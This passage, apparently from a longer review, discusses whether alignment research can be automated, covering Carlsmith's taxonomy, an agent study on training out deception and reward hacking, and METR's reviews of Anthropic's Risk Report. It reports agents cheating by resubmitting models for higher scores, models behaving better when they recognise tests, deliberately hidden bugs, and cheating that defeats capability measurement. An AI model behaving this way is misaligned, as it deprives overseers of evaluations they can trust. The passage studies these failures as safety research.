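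Another commenter asked whether training had only removed the visible signs of misbehaviour. Leike answered that the evidence included automated audits, other tests, tools for examining a model's internal workings, researchers' own investigations and the experience of millions of users. The example of the ten studies shows why evidence from such different sources is needed, though all the evidence Leike listed concerns systems that people can still understand.

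Others have since become less optimistic. In lectures in late 2026, Christiano argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thinks developers cannot yet rely on any of the proposed fixes, including penalties for cheating. This challenges Leike's second step, because an AI researcher that pursues high scores has a reason to please its reviewers.

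### Some alignment research is easier to check

The disagreement is partly about which research people have in mind. In 2025 Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divided research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a clear measure improved, such as the rate at which a model cheats.
- In "normal science", experts ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to test next. Carlsmith includes mathematics here, because its methods of checking are strong.
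- In "conceptual research", people can only think and argue about the answer, as in philosophy or predictions about the distant future.

Whether research counts as conceptual here depends on how it is evaluated, not on how original the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it would not count as conceptual research because people could test it with mathematics and observations.

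Carlsmith classes much of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it, since people have a good record of judging such work. Experiments on AI models are also faster than those in biology or physics. Conceptual work, such as identifying new dangers or planning an overall strategy, is a bigger concern because experts in comparable fields often never reach agreement.

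The proposal is therefore to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

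Carlsmith also points out, as Leike's third step does not, that experts judging a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. A manager reviewing an employee's code may catch innocent bugs but miss one the employee hid on purpose. So an expert who can reliably judge a human colleague's work may be less reliable on an identical paper from an AI system, unless there is separate evidence about how that system behaves. Researchers can gather such evidence by studying the system on tasks they can check, or by examining its internal workings.

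Carlsmith counts the safety assessment itself as at least partly conceptual, and so outside the easy group, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk. Bowkis and colleagues would add that single experiments raise the same difficulty, since they are meant to reveal something about a different, more capable system. Carlsmith hopes that people can do most of the conceptual work needed to build the first human-level AI researcher, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

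### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Anthropic's study of April 2026 showed that AI agents could greatly improve a single research score. Four months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical task of training bad behaviour out of a model. The researchers chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). They cite Bowkis and colleagues as a reason for the choice. Benchmark scores determine whether a fix works, so a reviewer's poor judgement cannot let an error through.

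For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, described it in writing before seeing any result, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. It then received a score, which was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the method failed to improve any one of them. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one more benchmark secret. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

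The best methods covered between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the distance. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on the secret benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find a method that generalised.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because each agent result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

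In the experiment closest to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, it had tried more than 50 solutions against the same audit, so selection probably inflated the 65% somewhat. The audit also covered only the ten chosen failures.

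A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model to get another chance at a higher score. None of these became a reported method. But Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases, so it may have missed tricks that it did not recognise as cheating.

The study supports Leike's claim that AI systems can already do useful alignment research when progress is measurable. It doesn't test the claims of Bowkis and colleagues, because it avoids the tasks they are concerned about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that some dangerous failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore think alignment could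 improve more slowly than AI abilities.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can hardly tell whether its training simply taught the model to do well on them. The secret benchmark in Chen and colleagues' study guards against the crudest form of this.

### Outside experts review a safety claim

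Anthropic has already published the kind of assessment this research is meant to support, and outside experts have judged it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that Anthropic has failed to notice.

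Four lines of evidence support the second of these claims: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that Anthropic designed to be adversarial, an examination of how it trained the new models, and tests of the new models. If models often recognise tests and behave better in them, at least some of this evidence would weaken at the same time, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is unlikely to be independent of the models being assessed.

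In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the public version leaves out also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

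The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion but little of the argument for it. They relied on the part about what the model can do, which experts can assess best, since it is easier to find out whether a model can do something dangerous than whether it would choose to. But that part of the argument will weaken as models improve. It also assumes that testers can measure a model's abilities, and METR had already found that cheating made those of GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure.

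Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review, on the danger that AI systems will speed up AI development itself. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but adds that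 those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic removed the most important evidence for that estimate from the published version, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that passages were missing, but not what they contained. Other experts therefore have to trust the four people who saw the evidence. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR's independence because it needs Anthropic's cooperation to do this work.
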